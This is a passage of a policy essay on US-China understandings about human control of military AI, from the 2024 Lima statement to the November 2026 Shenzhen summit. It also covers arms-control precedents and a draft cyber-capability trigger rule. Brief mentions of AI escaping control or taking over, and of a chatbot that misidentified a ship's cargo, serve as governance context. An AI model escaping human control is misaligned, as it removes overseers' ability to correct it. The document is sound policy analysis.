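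Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons. The Chinese wording in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from the state broadcaster CCTV, matches both American sentences almost phrase for phrase. Jake Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered the statement the one notable development in an American text that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

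For the United States, the statement mostly repeated existing policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Washington therefore got a Chinese statement it had wanted without giving anything up. No public evidence shows that China planned to let a machine decide on a launch, so nobody outside its government can tell whether its plans changed.

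The Lima understanding is also limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves both armed forces free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and the choice of targets. A president who had ten minutes to decide and relied on an assessment written by AI would still be in control under its terms. The two governments didn't define human control or agree on any way to check it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

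The second understanding is much less clear, because the two governments have not published a shared text. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and most of what outsiders know about the result comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

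Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported the meeting differently. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The sentence records Xi's own view and doesn't mention armed forces. The only new joint product the article reports is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". Trump mentions super intelligence once, alongside farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. Global Times' English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), matches this account.

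The table sets these statements beside the Lima wording.

| Statement | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, first version | "Any military decisions that SI makes" | Humans "always" involved |
| Bessent, second version | "Major military actions" | AI may not be autonomous |
| Bessent, third version | Launching a "major military operation" | A human being involved |
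| Xi on Shenzhen, in Xinhua's account | AI in general | Human control at all times |

The Straits Times reported that Bessent gave all three versions in the same interview, but they would have very different effects. Many American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot down an incoming missile without human approval. Bessent's first version seems to forbid that, while his third would allow it and much other autonomous fighting, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

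Xi had already said the same at the White House on 24 September, when he called for keeping AI technology under human control and preventing its misuse, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). The Chinese record therefore contains no sign that he added a military commitment in Shenzhen. Xi may have agreed privately to more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one.

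Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Negotiators would have to define at least "major" and "involved". Bessent's wording leaves unclear whether "major" covers a cyberattack that switches off a city's electricity without soldiers or missiles. "Involved" could mean that a commander approves a whole operation at the start or confirms every strike, a question raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

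A recent near miss shows how little human involvement can guarantee. CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces on patrol had prepared to board a merchant ship that, according to an intelligence report, was carrying nuclear material. The boarding did not go ahead because an officer looked into the report and discovered that an analyst had prepared it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV, which retold the story, had an obvious interest in an American embarrassment. But if the account is right, people were involved throughout, and a boarding would have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions.

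### Whether conduct changed

No public evidence shows that either understanding has changed what the two armed forces do. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" military that would use the technology more quickly in training, intelligence and combat. In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. All this increases the pressure on the people who are supposed to stay in control, though none of it breaks the Lima understanding.

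Two weeks is too short a time to judge Shenzhen by its effects. The narrow version of the understanding would probably require no change from the Americans, because Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. Liao supports the idea but warns that commanders will come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also says that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

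Statements like these have some value. A Chinese general who wanted to automate a nuclear launch would now have to contradict Xi in writing, and an American one would have to explain to allies why the policy had changed. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't yet create even that obstacle, because nobody can quote it. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. They could fix this with one sentence in their action plan that both governments publish in both languages.

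### Two rules that came early and one that came late

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the best-known example of rivals agreeing on rules before a technology matured. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim the Moon as territory. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it more than two years before anyone landed there, when neither could be certain of arriving first. The two governments reached the treaty in steps. In 1963 both said they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from doing so, and a UN declaration of principles followed.

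The ban required states to give up little, which probably helped as much as the timing. A bomb in orbit is harder to control than a missile in a silo and serves much the same purpose. The treaty did not ban those missiles, even though they fly through space. The Soviet Union also tested a weapon that would travel part of the way around the Earth before coming down. American officials decided that this did not break the treaty, since the weapon would not complete an orbit. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. No state is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

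States banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, just as such weapons were becoming available. A Chinese manufacturer had offered one for sale that year, and the Pentagon cancelled an American one the month the ban was adopted. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they valued more, for measuring distances and guiding bombs. It doesn't provide for inspections, but blinded soldiers would be hard to hide, and there has been no known large-scale use.

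The Baruch Plan for controlling nuclear technology came after one state already had the bomb, and it failed. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of cheats. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that states should ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterwards.

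Each side asked the other to go first. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own project while the United States kept its bombs and its knowledge. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. This is an almost pure case of Fearon's commitment problem. The American plan might have failed anyway, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949.

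If general intelligence is as powerful as its developers expect, it looks much more like nuclear weapons than like blinding lasers, because it would be valuable to every part of the state and dangerous to be without. Particular misuses of AI, such as helping amateurs make a pathogen, look more like blinding lasers. Neither government wants to see them, and each would give up little by forbidding them.

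### Five ways to write a rule early

Negotiators can choose between several kinds of rule, which differ in how well they hold up as technology and the balance of power change. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Kind of rule | Example | If the technology changes | If one side pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel pledges | Lima | Broad wording lasts | Either side can drop its pledge |
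| Principles first | The 1963 declaration on space | Vague principles last | The leader interprets them |
| Capability triggers | The draft below | Tests need frequent revision | The leader bears the duty first |
| Expiry and review dates | The 25-year term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The deadline forces an update | The leader can leave at the deadline |
| Rules on conduct | The ban on using blinding lasers | The rule still applies | The leader has to hold back, but may deny responsibility |

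Parallel pledges are the easiest to get and the easiest to abandon.

Principles can prepare the way for a treaty, as they did in space, but states can also keep repeating them without agreeing to anything further. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the statement in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and hinted at using nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated it in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no time frame and made no arms control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Principles seem to help when negotiators are already working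 on a more specific agreement.

Expiry dates make it easier to agree to a rule that may turn out badly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But an expiry date can end a useful agreement at a bad moment. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

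Dates for particular tasks are less risky and make delay visible. The voluntary accord between the White House and six American technology companies now has such dates, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The companies promised to hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord has no legal force, but on 1 February anyone can ask the companies for the standards. The Shenzhen understanding offers no similar way to check on Washington or Beijing.

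Rules on conduct, such as a ban on using AI to disable hospitals, don't need rewriting when models improve, but the victim of an attack still has to show who was responsible.

### A draft trigger rule

A trigger rule takes effect only when a model passes a test. It suits the early stage of a technology, because governments can agree on what they would do about a danger before anyone knows when it will arrive or who will cause it. A rule for cyberattacks could read:

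1. Test: before a developer releases a model, or gives its staff general use of it, a named government agency lets the model attack a simulated company network 20 times. The network has active defenders, the model has good tools, and its safeguards are off.
2. Threshold: the model takes over the network at least once.
3. Duty: the government tells the other side within 72 hours that a model has crossed the threshold, without naming it. For 90 days the developer does not publish the weights or offer the unrestricted model to the public. Both governments use the time to help hospitals, utilities and banks repair their systems.
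4. Review: technical staff from both sides update the network every six months. The old test applies until they agree on a new one, and the rule expires after two years unless both governments renew it.

One success in 20 attempts is a strict threshold, but attackers can try many times and need to succeed only once. A model that takes over the network in 10% of attempts would cross the threshold in about 88% of test rounds, and one that succeeds in 1% of attempts would cross it in about 18%. The agencies would therefore catch most capable models and a few weak ones, but would sometimes miss a model that posed some danger.

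The duty has two parts because the two countries release models differently, and either part alone would look like a trick to the side it burdened more. A delay in publishing weights would mainly affect Chinese companies, which publish most of theirs. The Americans would have to give warnings more often, as long as they reached each new capability first.

The rule's worst weakness is that each government would assess its own developers' models, and one that didn't want the delay could tell its testers not to try very hard. The rule would also not cover harmful models that criminal groups trained themselves. But a warning from either side would be useful even if the other never sent one, since the recipient could start repairing its networks.

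### How thresholds age

Governments have so far preferred thresholds that are easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But as training methods improve, such a threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant for.

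Thresholds based on ability also become outdated. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held throughout, the length rose about 14-fold in the 18 months between the Lima meeting and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Had negotiators in Lima set a threshold of one hour to catch exceptional models, it would have caught fairly ordinary ones by the Beijing summit, when the best would have managed tasks of about 14 hours.

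The estimate may not hold for long, and a small change in it makes a large difference to the growth in task length. If the doubling time were eight months, the rise over the same period would be less than fivefold. At the faster rate, task length grows almost sixfold between annual reviews and about 2.4-fold between reviews six months apart. Annual diplomatic meetings are therefore too infrequent to keep such a threshold current.

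A model that could attack a hospital in 2024 remains just as dangerous when many later models can do the same, but the duties that apply to it go out of date. A 90-day delay gives defenders valuable time when only one developer has a capability, but almost none when anyone can download a similar model. Reviewers should therefore check whether each duty is still useful, as well as whether the number is right. Testing models against a network with up-to-date defences would help a little, because the test becomes harder as defenders improve.

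### Why "before AGI" is a poor deadline

Many proposals set the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their only deadline, but forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May and reported a median date of 2050 among forecasts that assumed AGI would arrive before 2100. A government has to negotiate now if it believes the 2028 date, but can leave the talks to its successors if it believes the 2050 one.

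The forecasts also define AGI differently. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Some people think AGI has already arrived under looser definitions. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión discussed the claim that it had arrived with OpenAI's newest model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that claim.

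Official US terminology makes the deadline even harder to use. CCTV reported that on 29 September Trump signed an order requiring the US government to call AI "super intelligence" and to stop recognising the older term. Because the new term covers AI that already exists, an agreement to settle the rules "before super intelligence" would already have missed its deadline under official US usage.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in October 2025 the two partners agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim. Washington and Beijing have no panel that both would trust. A state that had built AGI would also have a strong reason to deny it if an announcement triggered obligations. Calendar dates and test results would be clearer triggers, because both sides can tell when they have been reached.

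### Whether restraint serves self-interest

All these rules require a government to hold something back, and there are several recent arguments that doing so is in its own interest. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. If the winner would gain overwhelming military power, its rivals have a strong reason to attack first. A hurried project could also lose control of what it builds, or give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home.

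Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side does best when both hold back, and cheats only because it fears that the other will. Better verification could solve a trust dilemma but not a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement over which one describes the race is therefore largely about whether a state would want to win even if it knew that its rival had stopped.

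*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage any AI project that comes close to giving one state dominance, and argues that fear of this, more than trust, should deter such projects. But a rival may not know how close a project is, and could sabotage an ordinary data centre by mistake. Alexandr Wang, a co-author who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026, according to VOA, that he finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling an AI a thousand times more capable than people, and that researchers need to leave the "default path".

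Other prominent figures also favour restraint. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told CCTV that the Americans and Soviets cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a global slowdown of the most advanced AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik. The three executives know the technology well, but their companies might benefit if a slowdown held back competitors.

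The Trump administration puts the American lead first. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC, arguing that the best defence against Chinese models is for American companies to remain at the frontier. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

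Bessent's argument is fairly strong on misuse, since a defender with the best model can find flaws before attackers do. It is weaker as a reason to reject every rule, because a lead does not stop criminals from downloading an already published model, and it does not reassure a rival that expects to lose everything. Bessent himself said that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

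China has also rejected a slowdown. In Shenzhen, Xi urged other Pacific leaders to keep technology development open, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). At the White House in September, he told Trump that their countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. China is in second place, so a freeze could make its gap with the United States permanent. It already regards the American chip controls as a slowdown that applies only to China.

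Neither government therefore supported a general slowdown in early December 2026. Narrower limits have better prospects because they take less from whoever is ahead. In the earlier example, a state would refuse a rule that took 20 points from the leader once it was about 71% sure of leading. If the rule took only 2 points from the leader and still spared the laggard 50, a state could accept it even when 96% sure. An agreement not to publish models that help amateurs make pathogens might take about that little from the leader, while an agreement to stop training better models would take far more.
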